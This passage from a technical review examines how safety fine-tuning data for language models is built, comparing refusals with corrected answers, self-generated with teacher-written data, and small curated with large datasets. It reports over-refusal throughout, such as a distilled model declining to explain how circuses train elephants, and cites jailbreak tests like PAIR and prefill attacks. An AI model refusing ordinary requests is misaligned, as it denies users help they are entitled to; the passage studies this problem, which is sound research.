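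The two datasets also use different prompts, so neither comparison shows that reasoned answers are worse in general. Lee and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with their self-generated refusals, training one version of each model with the reasoning and one without it. They scored each model by averaging its harmful-response rates on three tests with its over-refusal rate, so lower is better. Removing the reasoning worsened this score from 29.5% to 44.4% for R1-7B and from 19.1% to 33.7% for R1-8B, and it also lowered R1-8B's reasoning accuracy. But for Qwen3-0.6B the score improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. Reasoning in the training answers seems to help some models and not others, even when every answer to a harmful prompt ends in a refusal.

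### A correction can be a refusal

In Huang and colleagues' example from SafeChain, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations. The model reasons for several paragraphs, then declines, gives a legal and ethical reason, and invites other questions. Their experiment therefore largely compares refusing without reasoning to refusing after reasoning.

For this reason, refusals and corrections are only partly distinct, and how much they differ depends on the prompt. These three examples show how the training answers might differ.

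| Prompt | Answer in refusal training | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful: "How do I read my ex's email without her knowing?" | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | "I can't help you get into her account. It would violate her privacy and is probably illegal. If you need shared bills or photos, ask her directly or through a lawyer." |
| Dual-use: "How do thieves steal cars with keyless entry?" | The same refusal, or a full technical answer | "They often extend the signal from a key inside the house. Keep your key in a signal-blocking pouch, and use a steering lock." |
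| Harmless: "How do I kill a Python program that has frozen?" | Instructions for stopping the program | The same instructions |

The two answers to the email question withhold the same information, and the correction is a kinder and more informative refusal. *PsychoSafe* (2026) collects 8,019 prompts with similar refusals that acknowledge the user's feelings and suggest something constructive. For the Python question, both methods should use the same answer. The methods differ only if someone mistakes the question for a harmful one, or if training on other refusals makes the model decline it anyway.

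The choice between corrected answers and trained refusals matters most for the car question. Someone using refusal training has to treat the question as harmful, which leaves car owners without help, or as harmless, which could let the model explain how to build the equipment. A corrected answer can help car owners without giving those instructions.

### Rewarding answers that are both safe and useful

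OpenAI's safe-completion training is the most developed attempt to teach this middle course. To show how refusal training fails, Yuan and colleagues asked o3, a refusal-trained OpenAI model, for technical details of how to ignite a pyrotechnic at a distance. The model gave them in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information was worded slightly more suspiciously.

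Their method scores the answer instead of trying to guess the user's intentions. After an SFT stage that teaches the different kinds of answer, reinforcement learning uses the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a serious violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers a clear reason and good alternatives.

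Suppose the model tries three answers to the car question. Instructions for building the thief's equipment might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, giving 0.1. The general explanation with advice for owners might score 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, giving 0.7. The model learns to prefer this last answer because the two scores are multiplied, so an answer needs both safety and helpfulness to earn a high reward.

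Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. One comparison used two experimental models that were meant to differ only in safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

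| Model | Answers that reviewers rated safe | Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, automatic graders rated the safe-completion model safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mild. Human reviewers rated its responses clearly unsafe a third less often.

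Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point out of four on malicious prompts. The scale gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point by adding safety education to a refusal, or two by offering alternatives. These additions are useful to users, but the higher score doesn't mean that the model found a safe way to help with malicious requests.

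On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, the experimental models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. The released models differed more. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Some of that difference may come from better training, and some may come from GPT-5 Thinking being a better model.

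Even the controlled comparison leaves some doubt about the cause. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that models previously had to refuse, such as an overview of common car-theft methods. The paper also doesn't say whether the experimental models trained on the same safety prompts. Human reviewers found no loss of safety, which is reassuring because they applied their own standards.

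### General answers can still be dangerous

Later tests show that the middle course is difficult to follow. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. They scored the helpfulness of 20 models' answers from 0 to 1, giving unsafe answers zero. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, averaged only 0.56, and the average for all the models was 0.42. Malicious prompts lower these averages because they often allow little safe help, but the average on dual-use prompts was still only 0.48.

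Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Direct answers were often unsafe, and so were answers that stayed on the risky topic but left out the details, because the latter could still reveal a weak point or an effective strategy. Answers that changed the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often.

People writing corrections may find it useful to change an unsafe answer's purpose, for example by giving advice on protecting a car from theft, because a vaguer version of the answer may still be harmful. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models chose how to answer each prompt and may have changed the purpose mainly when that was easy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded all the answers, including its own.

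### Training on reframed answers

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of reframing into training data. A model first rewrites a sensitive prompt to bring out a legitimate reason someone might have for asking, then uses the new prompt to revise its original answer. A judge keeps only the revisions it finds more helpful than the originals, and SFT trains the model to give them in response to the original prompts.

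The researchers trained seven models and compared their answers with those of the original models on sensitive prompts held back from training. They also measured how often the trained models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Model | New answer more helpful | Original more helpful | Compliance on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.7% | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.0% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
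| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1% | 16.4% | 24.3% |
| Phi-4 | 64.5% | 19.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 62.4% | 23.0% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.4% | 54.3% | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.2% | 60.8% | 38.8% |

Five models became more helpful, and the two Mistral models became less helpful. For the six models with published results, the judge rated the old and new answers equally harmless in at least 91% of comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B's high HarmBench rate comes mostly from requests for copyrighted text; the model complied with only 2.5% of ordinary harmful requests. Mistral 7B's published rates are 76% for ordinary requests and 18.5% for copyright requests, but these match its overall rate only if they are swapped.

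These results show that the models became more helpful without an obvious loss of safety, but not that they became safer. The HarmBench rates cover only the trained models, so we can't tell whether training increased compliance. When Manoranjan and colleagues tested reframing without training, the benefit was greatest on the most harmful prompts, which the original models usually refused. On harmless prompts, the judge preferred the reframed and original answers about equally often. Reframing therefore mainly replaced refusals with more informative safe answers.

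Gemma 4 31B both selected the training answers and graded the results. Two other judges agreed with it on 74% to 92% of the helpfulness comparisons, so the gains probably don't just reflect one judge's bias. The researchers didn't train any model on plain refusals. Their closest comparison was a method that trains models to reason about safety before they answer. That method often produced bare refusals, and SHARD's answers were significantly more helpful than its answers for four of the seven models.

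The paper also reports results for five of the trained models on the 200 XSTest prompts that a model should decline. The models declined between 81.5% and 95.5% of these prompts. The paper gives no results for XSTest's harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether SHARD reduces over-refusal. Some answers are hard to classify because they both refuse and correct. For example, Phi-4's answer to a question about the process for "terminating people I don't like" began with an apology and a refusal, then explained how to dismiss an employee properly.

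### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to keep the prompts and the writer the same and change only whether the training answers refuse or help. OpenAI's controlled comparison comes closest to testing the two approaches as developers would use them, but it also changed the reward and may have used different prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* isolates the effects of parts of a refusal, and Lee and colleagues isolate the effect of the reasoning before one. Neither study includes helpful answers to the same risky prompts.

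Such an experiment would be fairly simple. One rewriter could write three answers to each hard prompt: a bare refusal, a refusal that gives reasons and alternatives, and the most useful safe answer. The researchers would train several copies of a model on each type of answer, with the same harmless examples mixed in, and then measure harmful responses, over-refusal and ability. Most of the prompts would have to be dual-use, because for a plainly harmful request, such as breaking into someone's email, the last two answers would be almost identical.

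## Does the rewriter have to be a stronger model?

The rewriter doesn't have to be a stronger model. In most direct comparisons, models trained on their own safe answers became about as safe as models trained on a stronger model's answers, or safer, and they usually kept more of their reasoning ability. However, these experiments mainly taught models to decline harmful requests, which takes little knowledge, so the results may not apply to corrections that depend on facts the model doesn't have.

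### What a stronger model adds

The student is the model being trained, and the teacher is a model that supplies answers or scores for it. If a student has learned that antibiotics cure colds, it can't correct its own bad advice, but a stronger teacher probably can. A stronger model should also be better at following a long safety policy, and it can answer prompts that the student fails. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to filter the refusals their student models wrote. It rejected 12.9% of those from R1-1.5B but only 0.5% of those from R1-8B.

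In one *STAR-S* test, a stronger teacher clearly helped. The researchers gave several models the same written safety rules and prompts, then used SFT to train two 14-billion-parameter students on each model's answers. The table shows the average percentage of safe answers across six jailbreak tests.

| Author of the training answers | R1-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 21.9% | 20.8% |
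| The student itself | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 88.7% | 87.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 92.9% | 91.5% |

All three teachers improved on R1-Qwen-14B's own answers by 6 to 12 points. For Qwen3-14B, the best teacher's advantage was only 4 points, and one teacher had none.

### Why another model's answers can do damage

If a training answer is very unlike the student's own writing, SFT has to change the student a lot, and some of that change is unrelated to safety.

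Suppose a student model has only four possible answers to a risky question, three safe and one unsafe, and it gives the unsafe one 60% of the time. The columns on the right show three sets of training answers.

| Answer | Student before training | Its own answers, unsafe ones removed | Its own answers, written under an instruction to refuse | A teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
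| Safe, in the student's usual style | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Safe, in a style it sometimes uses | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Safe, in the teacher's style | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance from the student | – | 0.92 | 1.11 | 4.61 |

The last row is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}$, where $p$ is the student's distribution before training and $r$ is the distribution of the training answers. Lee and colleagues show that for any set of safe training answers,

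$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the student answers safely (0.4 here) and $p^{+}$ is the student's distribution with the unsafe answers removed. The first term, 0.92, is the unavoidable cost of becoming safe. The second is the cost of any further change. It is zero for the student's own filtered answers, 0.20 for the answers written under an instruction, and 3.69 for the teacher's.

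The calculation treats all safe answers as equally good. If the teacher's answer is more accurate or useful, the extra change may be worth making. Lee and colleagues accept that distance alone doesn't determine how well the trained model performs.

They also measured the mismatch in real data using perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity was 1.55 on its own safe answers and 7.35 on STAR-1's. The student therefore gave a typical token a probability of about 0.65 in its own answers and 0.14 in STAR-1's. Part of this gap comes from the sampling settings, which favoured tokens that the student already found probable.

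A student can also pick up a teacher's unrelated traits, as when training on Gemini's answers passed on its confusion about the date.

### Self-generated answers against a teacher's

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues compared students trained on their own answers with students trained on SafeChain or STAR-1. The first number in each cell is the paper's combined safety figure for harmful answers and over-refusal (lower is better), and the second is average reasoning accuracy.

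| Student | No extra training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| R1-1.5B | 50.2 / 53.8 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 42.2 / 57.3 |
| R1-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

Self-generated answers gave the best safety figure for six of the seven students in the main experiment. The exception was R1-8B, where STAR-1 did better on safety but lowered reasoning accuracy by three points and raised the over-refusal rate to 12%. In another test on Qwen3-32B, self-generated answers lowered the safety figure from 19.7 to 5.6, while SafeChain raised it to 31.7.

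Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training answers and judged the trained models, but this overlap doesn't seem to explain the results, because the scores hardly changed when the researchers filtered with WildGuard instead.

SafeChain is a poor test of what a strong teacher can do, though. R1-70B, which wrote its responses, is often unsafe itself and, unlike the students, was not instructed to refuse harmful prompts.

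That instruction was essential. Without it, the researchers applied SafeChain's filter to the student's own answers, keeping a prompt only if all five samples were safe. A prompt that the student answers safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time, so the filter removes most of the hard prompts. Qwen3-8B's safety figure went from 19.6 with no training to 21.3, which is slightly worse. Self-generated data are therefore not enough if the filter discards the prompts the student fails on.

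In a fairer comparison, Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B and R1-1.5B the same instruction and had them write refusals for each other. R1-1.5B's safety figure (lower is safer) fell by 14.3 points when it trained on Qwen's answers and by 8 points when it trained on its own. Qwen3-1.7B was much safer than R1-1.5B before training, so a teacher of similar size can help if it is safer than the student. But training on the other model's answers lowered both models' reasoning accuracy, with Qwen3-1.7B losing 22.6 points.

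They also tried larger teachers from the student's own model family, but these didn't consistently improve the balance between safety and reasoning. They report this balance as the ratio of the change in reasoning to the change in safety, which doesn't show which student was safest.

### Stronger answers in preference pairs

The strongest evidence against stronger rewriters comes from preference training. *More is Less* tests six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on general and safety data, then DPO on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Only the source of the two answers varied. Each model then answered 100 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest harm score. The last column averages the published rates for all six models.

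| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Six-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 16% | 29% | 14% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Dataset's preferred answer | Dataset's rejected answer | 27% | 41% | 26% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56% | 66% | 54% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 50% | 68% | 55% |
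| Dataset's preferred answer | The model's own | 64% | 68% | 57% |

In the first two rows, a reward model chose the best and worst answers. On general tasks such as science questions and common-sense reasoning, the source of the answers made almost no difference.

The paper's explanation is that the two answers in a pair are too easy to tell apart when one comes from GPT-4o and the other from the student. A simple classifier separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps. The student can achieve this by writing more like GPT-4o, without learning what makes an answer safe. Once the loss is that low, the pairs have little further influence on training.

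The researchers couldn't identify the difference that the model was exploiting. When they paired the dataset's preferred answers with a model's own, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after they matched the answers' average length, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they matched the answers' relevance. With 100 test prompts, any of these changes could be due to chance. Pairs whose two answers were very hard to tell apart didn't work best, perhaps because the answers hardly differed in safety.

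The paper doesn't rule out another possible explanation. When GPT-4o's answer was automatically preferred, the student's answer was rejected, even if it was a good refusal. All six models had already had some safety training, so good refusals were probably rejected often, and DPO would then have made them less likely. Mixing answers from 11 models, including GPT-4o, did much less damage when a reward model chose the preferred and rejected answers.

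This could also explain why GPT-3.5's corrections made Zephyr safer in the 2024 red-teaming study, where GPT-3.5 had flagged every rejected answer as a failure. Developers who pair a stronger model's corrections with the student's answers should at least check that the rejected answers are unsafe.

### A student that improves over several rounds

The single round of self-training in *STAR-S* was only a baseline. In the full method, the student is given the safety rules and answers 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts and 1,000 general ones. For the WildJailbreak prompts, *STAR-S* often starts the student's reasoning with flawed reasoning that the student wrote earlier without the rules, so the student has to notice and correct the mistake. If the student still doesn't refuse a harmful request, *STAR-S* adds a hint that the request is harmful and the reasoning may be wrong, and the student tries again.

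WildGuard removes answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. SFT then trains the original model on the remaining answers, excluding the flawed opening from the loss. The newly trained model generates the data for the next round.

After two rounds, R1-Qwen-14B gave safe answers to 93.6% of the jailbreak prompts and Qwen3-14B to 95.8%. (One table in the paper gives 94.15% for Qwen3-14B, but the model's six scores average 95.8%.) The paper shows the gain from each round only in a graph, where safety rises steadily over three rounds. Scores on general ability tests changed by less than half a point. Over-refusal fell slightly for R1-Qwen-14B but rose from 6% to 14% for Qwen3-14B.

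These students did slightly better than the ones trained on stronger models' answers, which shows that a better procedure can make up for a weaker model writing the answers. It doesn't show that a student writes better answers than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, because the other students apparently had only one round of training, without flawed openings or hints.

### A teacher that scores the student's own answers

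In 2026, several groups tried a method in which the teacher doesn't write an answer at all. In on-policy distillation, the student answers the prompt, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

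where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $c$ is any extra instruction that only the teacher receives, and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, usually with a form of KL divergence. The teacher can be a second copy of the student. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), for example, the teacher is a copy that has the written safety policy in its prompt.

Suppose someone asks for a phishing email. The student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 as the first word and "Sorry" 0.1, while the teacher, a copy of the student with the safety instruction, gives them 0.05 and 0.8. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student writes "Sure" anyway, the teacher still supplies probabilities for the next word, so the student gets practice at recovering from an unsafe start, which clean corrections don't provide.

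In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared this method with ordinary SFT on five reasoning models, using SafeChain's prompts throughout. Their safety score is 100 minus the average of three harmful-response rates and two over-refusal rates, so higher is better. These are averages over the five models:

| Training | Safety score | Reasoning and coding |
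|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SFT on SafeChain's answers | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| On-policy distillation from a copy of the model | 89.7 | 67.9 |

On-policy distillation kept nearly all of the models' reasoning and coding ability. Fu and colleagues think this is because the student and teacher disagree mostly in the first few words of an answer, so training changes little else. The method also gave the best protection against attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer. These attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against R1-1.5B, compared with 14.3% after SFT on the model's own answers. But the method did worse than SFT for three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt.

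Some of the improvement may come from a better instruction. Fu and colleagues chose their teacher's instruction from 30 candidates, while the SFT version followed Lee and colleagues' recipe. In their own comparison, on Qwen3-0.6B with small adapters, Lee and colleagues found much less benefit from on-policy distillation. It improved the safety figure only from 29.7 to 28.9 and reasoning accuracy from 44.0% to 45.7%, and it took 37 hours instead of three.

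The method can also make a model less helpful. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, using a copy of itself that was given a set of safety principles. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 64.5% of the time for safety but only 25% for helpfulness. The trained model's answers had become short and formulaic. When a user asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and warned that they were abusive, while the trained model declined to explain them.

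The principles had made the teacher brief and cautious, and the student learned to imitate that. Wen and colleagues got better results by first using SFT to teach the model to give fuller answers under the same principles. *EOPSA* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the teacher's guidance breaks down late in an unsafe answer because the teacher has read so much unsafe text by then.

### Safer matters more than stronger

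A teacher can be weaker than its student and still be useful. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM, the small model from *Safety Pretraining*, to teach SmolLM2, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. SafeLM is much less capable than SmolLM2 but keeps its safety unusually well during later fine-tuning. Every model in the table also had the same ordinary safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on school mathematics and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

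| Model and teaching method | Harmful compliance before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, no teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, trained on text that SafeLM wrote | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, own text scored by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2, own text scored by an ordinary safety-trained model | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

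The benefit lasted only when the teacher's safety was unusually durable and the student trained on its own text. The three taught models looked almost equally safe before fine-tuning, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the difference. SafeLM also helped Llama 3 8B, a much larger student, whose rate after fine-tuning was 11.9% instead of 16.7%. But the advantage disappeared for SmolLM2 when at least 20% of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, and Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher to test.

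### What a model can't correct by itself

None of the self-training methods relies on the student's judgement alone. Lee and colleagues and *STAR-S* both told the student which requests were harmful, then used a guard model to discard bad answers. *More is Less* used a reward model to choose between the student's answers. Without such a check, a student that can't recognise an unsafe answer will keep it as training data, and further training will reinforce the mistake.

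Telling a small model that a request is harmful also seems to work better than asking it to decide. Lee and colleagues instructed Qwen3-0.6B to evaluate a prompt's risks or examine its intent before refusing. The resulting models were noticeably less safe than those trained with an instruction that simply said the prompt was harmful. They also warn that a model with no earlier safety training may not produce usable refusals under any instruction.

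A developer can test before training whether a model can write its own refusals. Fu and colleagues measure the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts where adding an instruction changes the model's answer from unsafe to safe. Across three models, instructions with higher flip rates led to safer students, although they tried only three instructions on each model. If any instruction makes most of the unsafe answers safe, the model can probably write its own refusals. Otherwise, the developer needs an outside teacher and should prioritize safety and similarity to the student over size. A student's weakness alone isn't a reason to pick a stronger teacher. On reasoning tasks, *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that external teachers beat self-distillation only for the larger student.

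The case for a stronger rewriter is much better when corrections depend on facts, as in medical advice. A guard model may not flag a wrong answer about antibiotics, so both the rewriter and the checker need to be accurate on the subject. A person could also do the rewriting, or the developer could use good answers that already exist. In the medical experiment, existing answers worked about as well as a language model's corrections.

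## Do small curated safety sets beat large noisy ones?

A thousand well-chosen safety examples can make a model safer than 40,000 weaker ones, but this doesn't mean smaller datasets are generally better. When researchers trained models on samples of different sizes from the same safety dataset, the larger samples usually worked better. In other experiments, a few hundred badly chosen examples made models much more dangerous.

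### Where the idea came from

The idea that a little good data is enough owes much to *LIMA*, a 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues on general instruction-following. According to Wang and colleagues, who built STAR-1, a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 carefully chosen examples did about as well as models trained on far more. The same year, Bianchi and colleagues applied a similar idea to safety in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* and found that adding a few hundred safety examples to ordinary fine-tuning data made models considerably safer.

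Meta's Llama 3 report also calls the quality of safety data more critical than the quantity. But it says the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model, so the amount still mattered, at least for the smaller model.

In safety data, "quality" can mean that the answers are correct, so that an example labeled "safe" contains a safe answer. It can also mean that the examples cover many kinds of harm, that they are difficult for the model being trained, or that the answers are close to that model's own style. A dataset can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, ten thousand flawless refusals to explain bomb-making would have correct answers but cover only one narrow kind of harm.

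### From 530,000 prompts to 1,000

STAR-1 is the best-known small safety dataset for reasoning models. Wang and colleagues started with harmful prompts from 18 public datasets and cut them down in three stages.

| Stage | Prompts left |
|---|---|
| Collect harmful prompts | 529,816 |
| Remove near-duplicates and prompts that resemble test questions | 40,961 |
| Keep only examples with perfect scores | 2,368 |
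| Balance the topics and sources | 1,000 |

The first cut removed 92% of the prompts, so the original collection had much less variety than its size suggests.

For each remaining prompt, GPT-4o picked one or more of eight categories of harm, such as privacy or self-harm. DeepSeek-R1 then received the prompt and a written policy for each category picked, and wrote its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o scored the reasoning and answer from 0 to 10 on whether they were safe, whether they applied the right rules and whether the reasoning was sound. Only about one example in 17 scored 10 on all three.

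To balance what was left, the researchers gave each example $x$ a discard score:

$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = p_s(x)\,p_c(x)$$

Here $p_s(x)$ is the share of the current dataset that comes from the same source as $x$, and $p_c(x)$ is the share in the same category. If 30% of the data comes from an example's source and 20% is in its category, the example scores 0.06. The score is zero unless both shares are at least average. The researchers removed the highest-scoring example and repeated the calculation until 1,000 remained.

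They trained five reasoning models on these examples, making five passes through the data. This took only 40 updates, and 45 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives average percentages over four safety tests and five reasoning tests.

| Model | Safe answers before | Safe answers after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
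| R1-7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| R1-8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| R1-14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| R1-32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

These gains are large for so little training. They are unlikely to come from circular grading, because GPT-4o selected the examples and a different model, Llama Guard, scored the trained models.

The dataset's thousand harmful prompts left a gap in coverage, and models trained on them refused some harmless requests. Two of these models averaged 68.9% on XSTest's harmless prompts, where a helpful answer earns full marks and a partial refusal earns half. To fix this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with a similar structure and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them. They added the 915 examples that passed a quality check, nearly doubling the dataset. The additions raised the XSTest score to 78.1% but lowered average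 safety from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### STAR-1's tests of size and selection

Wang and colleagues also trained two models on SafeChain, and on 1,000 examples from their own collection with an average score of 7.7.

| Training data | R1-1.5B, safe answers | R1-7B, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| 1,000 random SafeChain examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| All 40,000 SafeChain examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
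| 1,000 medium-scoring examples | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| 1,000 top-scoring examples (STAR-1) | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using 40 times as much SafeChain data raised safety by only 5.2 points for one model and 3.5 for the other. If the researchers also used five passes for the full dataset, the models trained on it got about 40 times as many updates, so the extra examples may not explain even this small gain. This fits Li, Yu and colleagues' finding that a much larger sample sometimes hardly helps.

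Selection mattered more. The top-scoring examples beat the medium-scoring ones by 14.3 and 9.4 points, though both sets were the same size and came from the same pipeline. This is the paper's best evidence that quality matters, but GPT-4o's score combines three different things, and the medium-scoring set may have had a different balance of topics.

STAR-1's lead of about 20 points over the full SafeChain dataset is harder to interpret because the two datasets differ in their prompts, the model that wrote the answers and the instructions that model received. More than half of SafeChain's prompts are harmless, so a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 450 harmful ones. The harmless examples probably reduce over-refusal, which this comparison didn't measure.

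The paper doesn't report results for a model trained on all 40,961 examples or on the 2,368 with perfect scores. It therefore shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 40,000 from another source, but not that they beat the larger collection they were selected from. The final selection step removed more than a thousand examples that had already passed every check, which may have made the model less safe.

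### UnsafeChain's subsets

Tomar and colleagues trained models on all 13,604 UnsafeChain examples, on 1,000 chosen at random, and on 1,000 they selected as hard cases. Their results mostly favour the full dataset, although they conclude that "quality outweighs quantity in alignment data". The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Test | Model | No extra training | 1,000 random | 1,000 hard | All 13,604 |
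|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | R1-8B | 64.8 | 65.6 | 73.6 | 77.2 |
| | R1-7B | 60.8 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 74.8 |
| | R1-1.5B | 38.4 | 37.2 | 35.2 | 64.8 |
| StrongREJECT | R1-8B | 31.6 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 49.0 |
| | R1-7B | 31.9 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 58.0 |
| | R1-1.5B | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 48.0 |
| JailbreakBench | R1-8B | 53.0 | 56.0 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| | R1-7B | 52.0 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 52.3 |
| | R1-1.5B | 1.0 | 44.3 | 47.7 | 53.0 |

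The full dataset beats the hard subset in eight of the nine rows and ties in the other. For the two smaller models, the gaps on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT run from 13 to 39 points, too large for the choice of test prompts to explain. For R1-8B, they are only 3.6 and 5 points. On JailbreakBench, which supplied no training data, the gaps are small or zero, except for a modest one for R1-1.5B.

This doesn't prove that quantity matters more, because two passes through a small set also give a model much less training. With the batch settings in the paper's appendix, the small sets gave a model at most 250 updates, compared with about 3,400 for the full set. On WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, the small sets left R1-7B and R1-1.5B within six points of where they started. The models may not have trained on the small sets long enough for them to work, which could also be true of STAR-1 in the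 same experiments. To match the full dataset's number of updates, a model would have to go through the small set about 27 times, which could cause other problems.

Tomar and colleagues base their argument for quality partly on a comparison with SafeChain, which they describe as large and loosely filtered. Across four safety tests and three models, the hard subset beats the full SafeChain dataset in six of the twelve comparisons and loses in the other six. They also correctly point out that the small sets preserved the models' general abilities by keeping them close to their original behaviour. However, a dataset that barely changes a model can't improve it much either.

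The comparison between the two subsets is fairer, since both have 1,000 examples. The hard subset did clearly better on R1-8B, but there was little difference on the other models. R1-8B's failures determined which prompts counted as hard, so difficulty may have to suit the model. Part of the hard subset's advantage on StrongREJECT probably comes from its 126 StrongREJECT prompts, since a random 1,000 would contain about 16.

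### When a few hundred examples make a model worse

Small size alone doesn't make a safety dataset effective. *GR-SAP*, which has models write their own safety data, also tested two public datasets, BeaverTails and AEGIS. It mixed each one into ordinary fine-tuning data at a 10% share, or roughly 700 to 1,000 safety examples. The table gives average harmful-response rates after fine-tuning.

| Safety data in the mixture | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
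|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| AEGIS | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| Self-generated, with unsafe answers replaced | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

Training on BeaverTails made three of the four models much more harmful than using no safety data, even though the researchers had removed every answer labelled unsafe. Some of the labels may have been wrong. An answer can also comply with a harmful request without saying anything clearly dangerous, and training on such answers trains the model to comply.

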